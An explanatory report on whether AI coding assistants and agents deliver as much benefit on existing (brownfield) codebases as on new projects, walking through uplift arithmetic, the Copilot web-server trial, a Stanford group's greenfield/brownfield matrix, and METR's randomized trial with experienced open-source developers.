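# Whether AI coding tools help with existing codebases as much as with new projects

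## What greenfield and brownfield work are, and how the benefit of an AI tool is measured

AI coding tools are programs that use a large language model to write or change software. They range from autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, to agents that edit many files and run commands on their own. Many programmers think these tools help a great deal in writing new software and much less in changing a large, old system. *Agentic Code Surgery for Brownfield Systems*, a proposal for making agents work more carefully, opens by stating this view as fact.

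The view treats three questions as one: whether the tools can do the work, whether they save developers time, and whether the software stays maintainable afterwards. The answers can differ. An agent may produce a correct change that takes its user longer to check than it would have taken to write by hand. A team may also finish features sooner but then have to do more rework, meaning changes to recently written code, often to correct it.

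### Greenfield, brownfield and legacy code

The terms come from the building trade, where a greenfield site is empty and a brownfield site carries the remains of earlier use. In software, greenfield work is work on a new project, with little or no existing code. Brownfield work is work on an existing system whose code, users and constraints limit what a developer can change. Richard Hopkins and Kevin Jenkins, two IBM architects, brought the term "brownfield" into software with their book *Eating the IT Elephant* (IBM Press, 2008). In a foreword, their colleague Chris Winter estimated that more than 90% of new development took place in brownfield environments, and that a dollar of new functionality cost four dollars by the time it ran alongside everything else. These are one engineer's estimates from experience, but Feathers (2002) had a similar impression. *Working Effectively With Legacy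 Code* called greenfield projects rare and said there is often 100 or 1,000 times as much old code as new.

Legacy code usually means old code still in use, often poorly tested or documented, that the people who wrote it no longer maintain. Feathers, a programmer and consultant, defines it more narrowly as code without tests. In an interview, itemis' *Going fast is making things worse*, he said the term originally meant code that you got from somebody else, and that he redefined it because the new definition shows people a way out. By his definition, even new code can be legacy code, because without tests nobody can tell whether a change improved the program or broke it. *Empirical characterization testing* (2025) defines it more loosely, as code with too few tests.

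*Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) defines a system as brownfield when its repository (the stored files and change history of a project) no longer fully describes how the system behaves. The difficulty is that the rest of that information is in people's heads, in neighbouring services, and in what other teams have come to expect.

So the labels combine a project's age, its size, the quality of its code, and how well the developer knows it. *Agentic Code Surgery* equates brownfield code with large, undertested and poorly maintained systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, covered projects that were ten years old and over a million lines long on average. Their age and size make them brownfield, but they had strict quality rules,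 and the developers had worked on them for five years on average. A result from such projects may not apply to a neglected payroll program that a contractor is opening for the first time.

A new project also does not stay greenfield for long. Osmani mentions the view that a project becomes brownfield once an agent has added code without the owner making each decision.

### How an assistant arrives at a change

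A coding assistant is any AI tool that helps write or change code. The simplest kind is autocomplete. While the programmer types, the editor puts some of the surrounding code into a prompt, the model suggests a continuation, and the programmer accepts or ignores it.

Most of what goes into that suggestion comes from training. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a training set of nearly 10 million repositories in more than 600 programming languages, and further training on filling the gap between the code before the cursor and the code after it. The project itself contributes only what fits into the prompt. The first version of GitHub's Copilot assistant used only the file on the screen, and a later one also searched the programmer's other open tabs for matching code (GitHub, 2023). The limit then was about 6,000 characters, perhaps 150 lines, but models now accept far more.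 Ordinary autocomplete suggests lines without running them, so no test result can correct a suggestion before it appears.

A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task done. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, instructions and access to the repository. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the loop in OpenAI's agent:

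1. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools.
2. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back.
4. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no further request.

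Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses a failing test as an example. The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

Training covers programming languages, public libraries and common patterns. It usually doesn't cover internal libraries, which are reusable code that an organisation wrote for its own use. To work with an internal library, the agent depends on the repository's source files, its change history, and any context file, such as AGENTS.md, where the team has recorded its rules and conventions for agents. Test results then show whether the edited program behaves as expected, but only in the situations the tests cover.

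A codebase's size matters because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent can read all of a small new project, but it has to search a codebase of a million lines, and a file it never opens cannot influence the change. Bolin notes that a long run of tool calls can fill the window, and the harness then replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may be lost in the process. The model also keeps nothing between sessions on its own. Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that it starts every prompt from a blank slate, so the surrounding software has to replay whatever came before. An agent that has worked out a billing module will have to do it again in the next session unless something saved its findings.

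### One change in two settings

Suppose a shop's program sends a payment company a request to charge a customer's card, and the request sometimes fails because of network problems. A developer asks an agent to add a retry.

Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, written for the payment company Stripe, lists what can go wrong with a request to charge a card: the connection fails before the request arrives, it breaks midway, or the charge succeeds but the reply gets lost. In the last case, the shop's program registers an error although the customer has paid, and retrying without checking charges the card twice. The usual fix is an idempotency key, a unique label that the program sends with the request and every retry. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the server saves its first result for each key and returns it for any later request with the same key.

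The agent's job is easy in a new project because it can use the payment company's public library, whose documentation and examples were probably in its training data. According to Leach, Stripe's Ruby library already retries failed calls with a key and waits longer after each failure. The agent may need to change one setting, write a test that simulates a lost reply, and run it.

Now suppose a fifteen-year-old system sends all its network traffic through an internal library. The payment company's old interface ignores idempotency keys, so the team has a rule that no code may resend a charge before checking whether the first one went through. Nobody wrote the rule down, and there are few tests. The agent searches the repository, finds that the network library has a retry option that other parts of the program use, and switches it on for payments. The existing tests pass because none covers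 a lost reply, and nothing else inside the loop signals a mistake. If the shop takes 100,000 payments a day and one in a thousand loses its reply after the charge has gone through, about 100 customers a day pay twice. The harness can restore an edited file, but Anthropic points out that it cannot roll back effects on remote systems.

This does not have to happen, because Osmani finds that agents infer quite a lot from the code itself. If a refund routine in the same system already checks before it resends, the agent can copy that pattern, which a new project would not have. A note in the change history about an old double-charging incident would also help. A good model may also mention the general danger unprompted, since it is widely discussed in public sources. But the fact about the old interface is not public, so the agent cannot find it unless it is in the repository. Software Mansion's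 *First steps in mature projects* observes that people in mature projects get such facts by asking colleagues on Slack, which agents cannot yet do.

The team can first write a characterization test, which records what the existing code does now so that developers notice a later change in behaviour. For this purpose, Feathers counts what the code did yesterday as correct, even if an outside standard demands something else. Here the test would drop the payment company's reply and record that the program sends exactly one charge. The careless retry then fails the test inside the loop, where the agent can still correct it. Osmani would go further and treat billing as a "red" zone, in which a person works alongside the agent at every step.

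### Uplift and its arithmetic

Uplift is the change in time or output that AI causes, compared with the same work done without it. Becker and colleagues define it for time as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so that −50% means half the time and +100% means twice the time. Take a task that needs 10 hours without AI. If it takes 6 hours with AI, the saving is 40%. If it takes 9 hours, the saving is 10%, and the two cases differ by 30 percentage points of time saved.

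A change in how long work takes gives a different percentage when expressed as a change in speed, and reports often switch between the two. Becker and colleagues use "speedup" for a change in time, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the word properly refers to rates. Their main result was that tasks took 19% longer with AI. At that rate, a 10-hour task would take 11.9 hours, which is a 16% drop in speed.

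| Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change in time | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | −40% | +67% |
| 10 | 9 | −10% | +11% |
| 10 | 11.9 | +19% | −16% |

The gap between the first two rows is 56 points instead of 30 when measured in speed, even though the time worked in each row is unchanged.

A gap can also arise when the tool writes code equally well in both settings. Let p be the share of a task that goes on writing code, and let s be the speed-up on that share. The writing used to take a fraction p of the total time and now takes p/s, while the rest stays as it was. Hence

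saving = p(1 − 1/s)

Suppose the tool doubles the speed of writing code in both kinds of project (s = 2). In a new project where writing code takes 60% of the task's time (p = 0.6), the tool saves 30% of the total time. In an old system where writing code takes 20% (p = 0.2), it saves 10%, and even a tool that wrote code instantly could save no more than 20%. The retry in the old payment system has a low p because the developer may spend the day finding out which five lines to change.

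In practice, p depends heavily on what counts as coding. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024, who put coding at about 11% of their working week. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites both that figure and an estimate of over 60%, which includes debugging and restructuring code. It also cites a study that observed 78 professionals for 3,148 hours and found that they spent about 58% of their time understanding programs. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) gives a range of 52–70% for understanding existing code before changing it. None of these figures is exactly the p in the formula, which is a share of one task and not of a working week that includes meetings, but they make a low p believable for brownfield work.

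The formula leaves out two things, which have opposite effects. One is the time that using the tool takes. Becker and colleagues found from screen recordings that developers with AI spent a smaller proportion of their time coding and searching for information, and spent some of it instead on prompting, waiting and reviewing output. If the tool saves one hour of writing on a 10-hour task but adds an hour and a half of supervision, the task takes 10.5 hours. The formula cannot produce such a loss for any s above 1.

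The other omission is help with tasks other than writing code. Most participants in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) reported spending less time writing code (80% and 82% at its two survey points), but participants also described getting to know unfamiliar codebases and legacy code faster. That second benefit could matter more. If p = 0.2 and s = 2 as before, but the remaining 80% of the task goes 1.25 times as fast, the saving rises from 10% to 26%. Most of it then comes from the reading and investigating that make brownfield work slow. These figures are again illustrative.

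### What could explain a gap, and what would establish one

Three explanations are worth separating, because each predicts something different.

The tool may lack information about internal libraries, conventions, or the double-charging rule. That lowers s or adds time for corrections, and the gap should shrink once somebody supplies the missing information.

Writing code may be a smaller share of the work in brownfield tasks than in greenfield ones. If so, better generated code alone would not close the gap in benefit. Tools would also have to speed up investigating and checking.

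Or the developers may already be fast in code that they know. If a change takes 6 hours with an agent, no matter who supervises it, a newcomer who would have needed 10 hours alone saves 40%, while a maintainer who would have needed 6.5 hours saves 8%. The tool and the code are the same in both cases, so if this explanation is right, newcomers to an old codebase should show a large uplift.

To establish that AI helps more with one kind of work than the other, a study has to measure both greenfield and brownfield work, each with and without AI. The tools, the developers and the measure of benefit have to be comparable throughout. The choice of measure alone can change the result. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at the bank BNY Mellon and found that 86% were satisfied with their assistant, while around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. The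 two answers correlated only weakly (r = 0.34). Becker and colleagues point out a different problem with counting output. With AI, developers may write wordier code or split the same work into more pull requests (proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they enter the repository), which raises the count even though no more work gets done.

"The same work without AI" can also be hard to find. Respondents in *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026) said much of their agent use was on unfamiliar code or on tasks they would otherwise have put off. If nobody would have done the task by hand, there is no clear answer to how many hours the agent saved.

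Much of the argument for a gap relies on comparing separate studies. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) compares a laboratory task in JavaScript that developers finished 55.8% faster with AI, field experiments at three companies in which they completed 26% more tasks, and METR's slowdown. It concludes that the gains concentrate on well-scoped tasks and on people with less knowledge of the context. That may well be right, but the studies differ in their tasks and participants, and the field experiments count finished tasks while the other two studies measure time, so the type of project is only one of several possible causes of the contrast. Becker and colleagues are more careful. They call their results "consistent with" substantial gains on small greenfield projects, but their trial included no greenfield projects to test this.

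## From an early greenfield trial to the Stanford comparison of new and existing projects

### A web server written from scratch

The laboratory task that developers finished 55.8% faster with AI was purely greenfield work. In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork for a trial published as *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). They randomly assigned 45 of them to work with Copilot, then an autocomplete tool running on OpenAI's Codex model. The other 50 worked without Copilot but could search the web. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

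Every participant had to write a toy HTTP server in JavaScript. An HTTP server answers a browser's requests for web pages. This one only had to read a request as text and return the right reply, such as the contents of a file or an error code if the file did not exist, without using a network. Participants received a template with a short description and twelve automatic tests, which they could read but not alter. They were timed from when they created their copy of the template until a version passed all twelve tests. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

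Those who finished needed 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the saving runs from 21% to 89%, which is equivalent to a Copilot average between 127 and 18 minutes when measured against the control group's average. So Copilot very probably helped with this task, but the size of the saving is uncertain. The averages exclude everyone who gave up. It seems that 35 people in each group finished (the paper's wording is ambiguous, but its success rates fit this reading), so about a quarter of the participants are missing, and those who remain are no longer a strictly random split.

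Even a precise estimate would be little guide to maintenance work, because the task lacked almost everything that makes brownfield work slow. The description was complete, tests defined what counted as done, the only existing code was a skeleton, and nobody had to maintain the result. In the formula for the saving, p(1 − 1/s), the share p of time spent writing code must have been close to 1. With p = 1, a saving of 55.8% corresponds to a speed-up s of about 2.3. The same speed-up on a task where writing code takes 20% of the time would save 11%. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied a standardised exercise rather than collaboration on large projects, and had not examined code quality.

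The trial's productivity figure has been repeated more widely than its caveats. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming, call it the most repeated productivity figure in their collection and find that every later study of a broader population reported a lower one. They conjecture that AI brings gains on new code but that these shrink or turn into losses on mature codebases, and they add that no study in their collection was designed to test this. Their table of productivity claims omits a data set, presented by a Stanford University research group the year before, that does at least separate results for new and existing projects.

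### How the Stanford group measures output

In the conference talk *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?*, Denisov-Blanch (2025) described a collection of code histories from more than 100,000 engineers at more than 600 companies. The histories come from Git, which most teams use to record each change, or commit, to their code. Most of the repositories are private. Denisov-Blanch prefers these because they show more of a team's work, whereas people may work on a public project only on the occasional weekend. The histories also cover the period before a company joined the study, so the group can compare the same team before and after it adopted AI.

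Commits and pull requests are easy to count in such data, but they vary in size, and fixing a bug that AI introduced adds to the count. Denisov-Blanch considers asking developers no better. When the group had 43 engineers rank their own productivity, their estimates were off from their measured rank by about 30 percentile points, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.17.

In the group's alternative, a panel of 10 to 15 experienced engineers independently answer questions about each commit, such as how long it would take to write and how easy it would be to maintain. The group then trains a machine-learning model to reproduce the panel's ratings, so that it can rate millions of commits. It defines a team's productivity as the amount of functionality the team delivers over time, as such a panel would judge it. Denisov-Blanch, Ciobanu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Expert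 Evaluations in Software Code Reviews*, reported that the model's estimates correlated with the human ratings at 0.82 for coding time and 0.86 for implementation time.

In a later talk, *How to Quantify AI ROI in Software Engineering* (2025), Denisov-Blanch compared a 350-person team's work in the four months before and the four months after it adopted AI in May 2025. Pull requests rose by 14%, but the maintainability rating fell by 9% and became more erratic, and rework rose to 2.6 times its previous level. Effective output, the group's estimate of useful work, rose by just 1%. A manager who counted only pull requests would have judged the rollout a success. Because the figures compare one team with its own past, other changes in those months may have contributed. They also don't separate new projects from old ones. The result isn't typical, either. In a pilot with about 120 developers at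 another company, rework also rose, but Denisov-Blanch still estimated a net gain of 15–20%.

The comparison depends on how good the model is. *Review of "Predicting Expert Evaluations of Software Code Reviews"* points out that the 2024 paper rested on 70 Java commits and 10 raters. The raters agreed well on coding time (0.81–0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately on maintainability (0.52), and nobody had compared their time estimates with recorded working hours. The review comes from BlueOptima, a company that sells a competing measure, but its objections are fair. The group behind the model has since done more checks. Denisov-Blanch has spoken of millions of panel ratings, and his colleague Simon Obstbaum, in a talk with Rob Willoughby of the company Tessl, said that the ratings also looked reasonable against time logs from some companies (Obstbaum and Willoughby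 (2026), in *AI Native DevCon 2026 London*). The group has not published those checks in a form that outsiders could examine.

Wordy AI-written code could inflate this measure too, because a longer change may appear to take longer to write by hand. The group counts rework separately, which reveals some of this inflation, but only if somebody soon trims the excess code.

### Gains by complexity and maturity

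Across the whole collection, Denisov-Blanch estimated that AI raised the amount of code delivered by 30–40%, but that rework reduced the net gain to 15–20%. The group compared greenfield and brownfield work in a much smaller sample of 136 teams at 27 companies, sorting the work by project maturity and task complexity. The data run to the first quarter of 2025.

The results exist in three slightly different versions. Two of them appear on a single slide from *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?*, a talk Denisov-Blanch gave later in 2025. The ranges in the slide's title differ from those in the chart below it.

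| Kind of work | Chart on the slide | Title of the slide | Spoken in the earlier talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenfield, simple | 35–40% | 30–35% | 30–40% |
| Greenfield, complex | 10–15% | 10–15% | 10–15% |
| Brownfield, simple | 15–20% | 15–20% | 15–20% |
| Brownfield, complex | 0–10% | 5–10% | 0–10% |

These are gains in output. On that scale, the Copilot trial's time saving on a toy server would be a gain of 126%, far more than companies gained even on simple greenfield work. Denisov-Blanch told the audience that people who build a personal project from scratch would see much larger gains than those in the matrix.

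Based on the midpoints of the chart's ranges, task complexity makes a larger difference than project maturity, by an average of 5 percentage points. Moving from simple to complex work lowers the gain by 25 points in greenfield projects and 12.5 in brownfield ones, an average of 18.75. Moving from greenfield to brownfield lowers it by 20 points for simple tasks and 7.5 for complex ones, an average of 13.75.

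That lead is the same in all three versions, for a reason that also shows how fragile it is. Write GS and GC for the gains on simple and complex greenfield work, and BS and BC for the brownfield equivalents. Then

average effect of complexity = [(GS − GC) + (BS − BC)] / 2

average effect of maturity = [(GS − BS) + (GC − BC)] / 2

Subtracting the second from the first leaves BS − GC, the gain on simple brownfield work (15–20%) minus the gain on complex greenfield work (10–15%). The cells that vary between versions cancel out, so the ranking depends only on which of these two gains is larger. The ranges meet at 15%, so a small error in either could erase simple brownfield work's lead.

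The matrix supports two other readings more firmly. AI helps with existing code, since simple changes to an old system gained at least as much as difficult work in a new one. Project maturity also matters when complexity is held roughly constant, because the gain on existing projects is less than half the gain on new ones in both rows.

The two effects can also add up. Suppose 70% of the work in a new project is simple and 30% complex, and that an old system has the opposite mix. The chart's midpoints then give an average gain of 30% in the new project and about 9% in the old one, a gap of 21 points. With an even mix in both, the gap would be 14 points. In this invented example, a third of the apparent disadvantage of old code comes from the old system's larger share of complex work.

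Individual results varied widely around these averages. The distributions start at −20%, and complex tasks were more likely than simple ones to show a loss. Denisov-Blanch said the causes of the losses were still unclear.

A second matrix compares gains by the popularity of the programming language instead of project maturity. In popular languages such as Python and Java, the slides show gains of 20–25% on simple tasks and 10–15% on complex ones. In niche languages such as COBOL, Haskell and Elixir, simple tasks gained 0–5% and complex ones ranged from −5% to +5%. Denisov-Blanch added that developers tend to drop a tool that helps only two times out of five. Many old business systems run on COBOL, so part of what looks like an effect of a codebase's age could be an effect of its language. That part is probably small if niche languages make up only 5–10% of development work, as he estimated.

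### How far the matrix can be trusted

Denisov-Blanch labelled the ranges "orientative guidelines". The greenfield and brownfield results are public only in talks and slides, not in a full paper. The group's website, Stanford's *Software Engineering Productivity Research*, lists four publications, none of which reports these results. One is the 2024 paper on the rating model, another tests how consistently language models review code, and two concern machine-learning research in general.

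That may be why some retellings mistakenly call the study a survey, although its presenter argues that surveys cannot measure productivity, and others turn the 27 companies into 27 countries. Attaching the figure of 100,000 engineers to the matrix is also misleading. The 136 teams average about five per company, and teams in the same company tend to share tools, managers and habits, so they provide less evidence than 136 independent cases would.

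The talk and the slides also don't define a greenfield project or a complex task. If the group classified projects by the repository's age, well-kept and neglected systems would be grouped together. If complexity came from the rating model, the ratings might not reflect the difficulty of finding the right place for a five-line change, because the model is applied to the change itself.

Nobody assigned AI or projects at random. Companies volunteer for the research. According to Stanford's *Impact of AI on Engineering Productivity*, they need at least 50 software engineers and receive an analysis of their own productivity in return. In Aviator's interview *AI and Developer Productivity* (2026), Denisov-Blanch acknowledged that the companies that join are often already worried about productivity. The group tries to compensate by comparing teams with their own past and with similar teams that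 don't use AI, but this removes only the differences the group can measure. For example, if companies give their new projects to the developers who are keenest on AI, greenfield work will look better for that reason alone.

Another limit is that the data end in early 2025, before most companies used agents that search a repository and run its tests. Most of the teams would have used autocomplete and chat, which have access to much less of an existing system. The matrix is therefore weak evidence for or against the agents of late 2026.

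The evidence is thinner still for a curve in which the gain from AI falls steeply as a codebase grows from a thousand to ten million lines. The slide labels it "illustrative", and Denisov-Blanch told the audience that it was less empirically proven than the rest. He gave three reasons it might hold: models get worse as their input grows, large codebases contain more irrelevant material, and they have more dependencies and business-specific logic. For the first, he cited NoLiMa, a test in which models of the time, such as GPT-4o, did much worse with 32,000 tokens (fragments of words) of input than with 1,000. NoLiMa tests whether a model can find a fact in a long text when the question shares few words with the passage, though he presented it as a coding result. Searching a codebase is a related task, but an agent can also search by file name or run the program.

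### Clean code and dirty code

Late in 2025 the group built an experimental index to measure a codebase's condition rather than its age. The index gives a score from 0 to 1 based on tests, types, documentation, modularity and general quality. Types are labels that state what kind of data each part of a program expects, so that a tool can catch mismatches before the program runs. Modularity is how far parts can change without affecting others. Denisov-Blanch then plotted this score against each team's gain over teams without AI and reported an R² of 0.40.

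R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted line or curve predicts from another. Here, cleanliness predicts 40% of the variation in gains, and the other 60% comes from other things. This doesn't mean that clean code raises productivity by 40%, and the figure alone doesn't show how much a team would gain by tidying up its code. For a straight line, an R² of 0.40 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63. Predicting a team's gain from its cleanliness score would typically give an error about 23% smaller than guessing the average for every team.

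That is still a strong association for a single factor. The number of tokens a team used, a rough measure of how much it relied on AI, had a correlation of only about 0.20 with its gain. Cleaner code could also plausibly cause larger gains, since an agent can use tests and types to correct its mistakes, and documentation gives it facts it would otherwise lack. But disciplined teams may both keep their code clean and use AI well, in which case cleaning up an undisciplined team's code would help less than the plot suggests. Denisov-Blanch warned that AI use can also affect cleanliness, because careless use makes a codebase messier, which then reduces what AI can do in it.

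If the association is at least partly causal, "brownfield" is too coarse a category. AI tools might help more with a well-tested old system than with a hurried new one, and the smaller gains for existing projects in the matrix would partly reflect the poor state of many old systems. The group has not published an analysis that separates the effect of cleanliness from that of maturity, which would be needed to show this.

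### Updates from 2026

The group's overall estimates have stayed modest. The late-2025 talk reported a median gain of about 10% for 46 teams using AI over 46 similar teams without it. In January 2026, Denisov-Blanch told Aviator that the median was 10–15%, with some teams at 20–30% and others at zero or below. He also said that the largest benefits came before and after writing code, in work such as understanding a codebase and debugging. This fits poorly with the matrix, because brownfield projects involve the most work of that kind. The tools may have become better at it since early 2025, or the benefit may be large only for teams that know how to get it.

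By the 2026 talk, the study covered roughly 150,000 engineers. Nearly every team had started using AI, so the researchers no longer had a comparison group and had to change their method. Obstbaum reported that the gap between teams at the upper and lower quartiles had grown from about 5% in 2023 to as much as 60%, though the change of method may account for some of that growth. The group has submitted a paper on how teams set up their repositories for agents. The talk included no new figures for greenfield and brownfield work.

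*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Denisov-Blanch, followed 802 developers at a single mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer, and the firm reached it in the tenth month. By then most developers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers measured the change in each developer's monthly count of merged pull requests after they first used AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. By this estimate, the count rose by about 12% at adoption and kept rising as developers gained experience.

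The increase was concentrated in repositories created since 2022 and "barely present in legacy ones". These developers had capable agents and could use them without limit, so newer tools had evidently not closed the gap at this firm, at least in the number of pull requests. The Stanford group distrusts such counts, but the added pull requests here were larger than before and contained proportionally more features and bug fixes, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

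Other differences between the old and new repositories could explain part of the result. The firm's old core, begun in 2012, is in Ruby, while the newer services use TypeScript, Python and Go. The number of repositories also grew from about 500 to over 1,000 during the study. If developers moved some work from the old core to new services, pull requests would rise in the new repositories and stagnate in the old ones even if AI helped equally in both.

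## METR's trials with developers working on their own repositories

From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial entirely on existing codebases. Becker and colleagues asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they wanted to do anyway in projects they already worked on, then randomly chose for each task whether the developer could use AI. Neither the Stanford group nor the firm that doubled its pull requests randomized AI use. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

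The tools in that trial are long out of date. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The trial still matters because METR recorded in unusual detail what happened when developers used AI in codebases they knew well.

### How the early-2025 trial worked

The developers typically had more than ten years of experience and had each made about 1,500 commits to the project. METR paid them $150 an hour. The tasks were ordinary work such as bug fixes and features, and took two hours on average because METR had asked the developers to split up anything longer. Before the coin flip, each developer forecast how long the task would take with and without AI. If AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none; otherwise, they couldn't use even AI autocomplete. They reported how long it took to get the change ready to merge,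 including any revisions a reviewer asked for.

To estimate the effect of AI, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the forecast of the time without AI. The proportional change in time is then e^β − 1. Including the forecast corrects for the AI tasks being slightly larger by chance. Developers had forecast that these would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. The AI tasks took 34% longer without the correction and 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

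In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reproduced the 19% slowdown from METR's public data and showed that the estimate depends on how the data are summarised. The 19% comes from an equation in logarithms, which describes the typical task. The slowdown was 24% in total hours, where long tasks count for more. But a confidence interval adjusted for the small sample just includes zero, so it is safer to conclude that AI didn't save these developers much time than that it slowed them down.

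AI could also have helped on most tasks despite the average slowdown. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the data cannot show which tasks it helped with. Lijo calculated that the two sets of times are compatible with AI having helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

### Felt speed and measured speed

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. After the trial they believed they had needed about 80, but METR estimated that they had needed 119. Outside experts were further off. Before the results were known, 34 economists predicted an average time saving of 39%, and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

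The developers' misjudgment of how AI affected their speed is a reason for caution about most of what people say on greenfield and brownfield work, because much of it rests on how fast the work felt. But their forecasts correlated fairly well with the time tasks actually took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. They seem to have known which tasks suited AI better, even though they misjudged its overall effect. A programmer who feels that AI helps more in new projects could therefore be right about that while misjudging how much it helps in both new and existing ones.

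The false impression may have arisen partly because working with AI took less effort. Some participants said it did, though others noticed no difference. After the trial ended, 69% kept using Cursor.

### The projects

The trial's averages of ten years and 1.1 million lines of code hide large differences between the projects.

| Project | What it is | Lines of code | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|
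| stdlib | Numerical library for JavaScript | 8 million | 9 |
| GHC | Compiler for the Haskell language | 1 million | 19 |
| jsdom | Browser imitation for testing web pages | 1 million | 15 |
| scikit-learn | Machine-learning library | 400,000 | 15 |
| flair | Language-processing library | 60,000 | 7 |
| mito | Spreadsheet tool for Python | 700,000 | 3 |
| trieve | Search service | 800,000 | 2 |

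Project ages are measured from the first Git commit, so GHC is older than its listed 19 years. The average size is pulled up by stdlib, which has 8 million lines. Without it, the average would be about 550,000 lines, and half of the 14 projects had roughly 350,000 or fewer. About a fifth of the tasks came from three projects that were two to four years old, but these were not greenfield projects, as the line counts of mito and trieve show.

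### Why AI may have slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and judged that five had probably contributed. They warn against relying heavily on any single one, with good reason, because comparisons between groups of tasks are imprecise. If the 246 tasks were split into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference in AI's effect between them would be about twice that of the overall estimate. The difference would have to be more than a quarter of the working time to be reliably distinguished from chance.

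Familiarity is the best-supported explanation for the slowdown. Before each task, developers rated how much experience they had with that type of task and how much documentation they would need. AI slowed them down more when they reported more experience or less need for documentation. One developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit) for the first time thought AI had saved three hours. METR calls the evidence moderate, and it has these ratings for only the later half of the tasks. The experience rating also concerns the type of task, not the codebase, so it is only a plausible inference that five years with a codebase has the same effect.

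The evidence on size and complexity is weaker. Developers complained that the tools did worse in large and complicated code, and one lost time finding and removing odd changes the tool had made in unrelated places. Becker and colleagues also note that earlier trials with more greenfield projects had found that the tools saved time. But they report no estimate comparing the larger or older projects in their own trial with the smaller or younger ones. Such an estimate would largely compare individual developers, because the trial covered 14 projects and nearly all of them had only one or two participating developers.

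In interviews, developers described problems with unwritten context. One said that the AI behaved like a new contributor and put edits in the wrong place. Another knew that a particular line had to stay because of an unusual case of backwards compatibility, and found this kind of knowledge very hard to pass on to the model. METR didn't test the effect of supplying the missing context, so the trial can't show how much of the slowdown came from its absence.

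The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. In the screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time with AI on reviewing and cleaning up its output. The projects' standards made this worse. METR had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents working on their own could often get the core of a task right in several of these repositories. But the agents typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules, so a maintainer might not merge their code.

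The fifth explanation is over-optimism. Developers could ignore the AI whenever it slowed them down, but people who believe a tool saves them a fifth of their time have no reason to stop using it.

Only size and unwritten context are properties of a mature codebase. Familiarity depends on the developer, and unreliable tools and overoptimistic users can also affect new projects. Every participant was working in an established codebase they knew well, so the trial cannot separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of working in an established codebase. Experiments with developers who are new to a codebase can help separate them.

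### One maintainer's tasks in jsdom

The jsdom project reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. Its sole active maintainer, who took it over in 2012, worked on 19 tasks over several weekends in March and April 2025, nine with AI and ten without, and wrote a report on each.

One of the AI tasks, writing a large number of tests for known bugs, was estimated at one hour and took four hours and twenty minutes. The agent didn't pick up the conventions of the many examples in neighbouring folders. It left out the link to the bug report, repeated the test's name in two places, and made up new things to test instead of reproducing exactly what the user had reported. After several improvements to the prompt, it produced three or four acceptable tests in a row. Then it went wrong again, possibly because the context window had filled up, and the maintainer had to restart it with the saved prompt.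 The agent's usual approach would have been good enough for a greenfield or throwaway project, but consistency matters in a codebase of a million lines.

Here the agent could read the files that contained the conventions, but the models of early 2025 often failed to use the information in the repository.

Public training data could even do harm, because jsdom has to follow official web browser specifications that change over time, and models had been trained on old versions. When the maintainer used Gemini 2.5 Pro to add a newer kind of style rule, the model kept including a numbered constant like those of older rules. The current specification has no such constant, and the model had made up its value.

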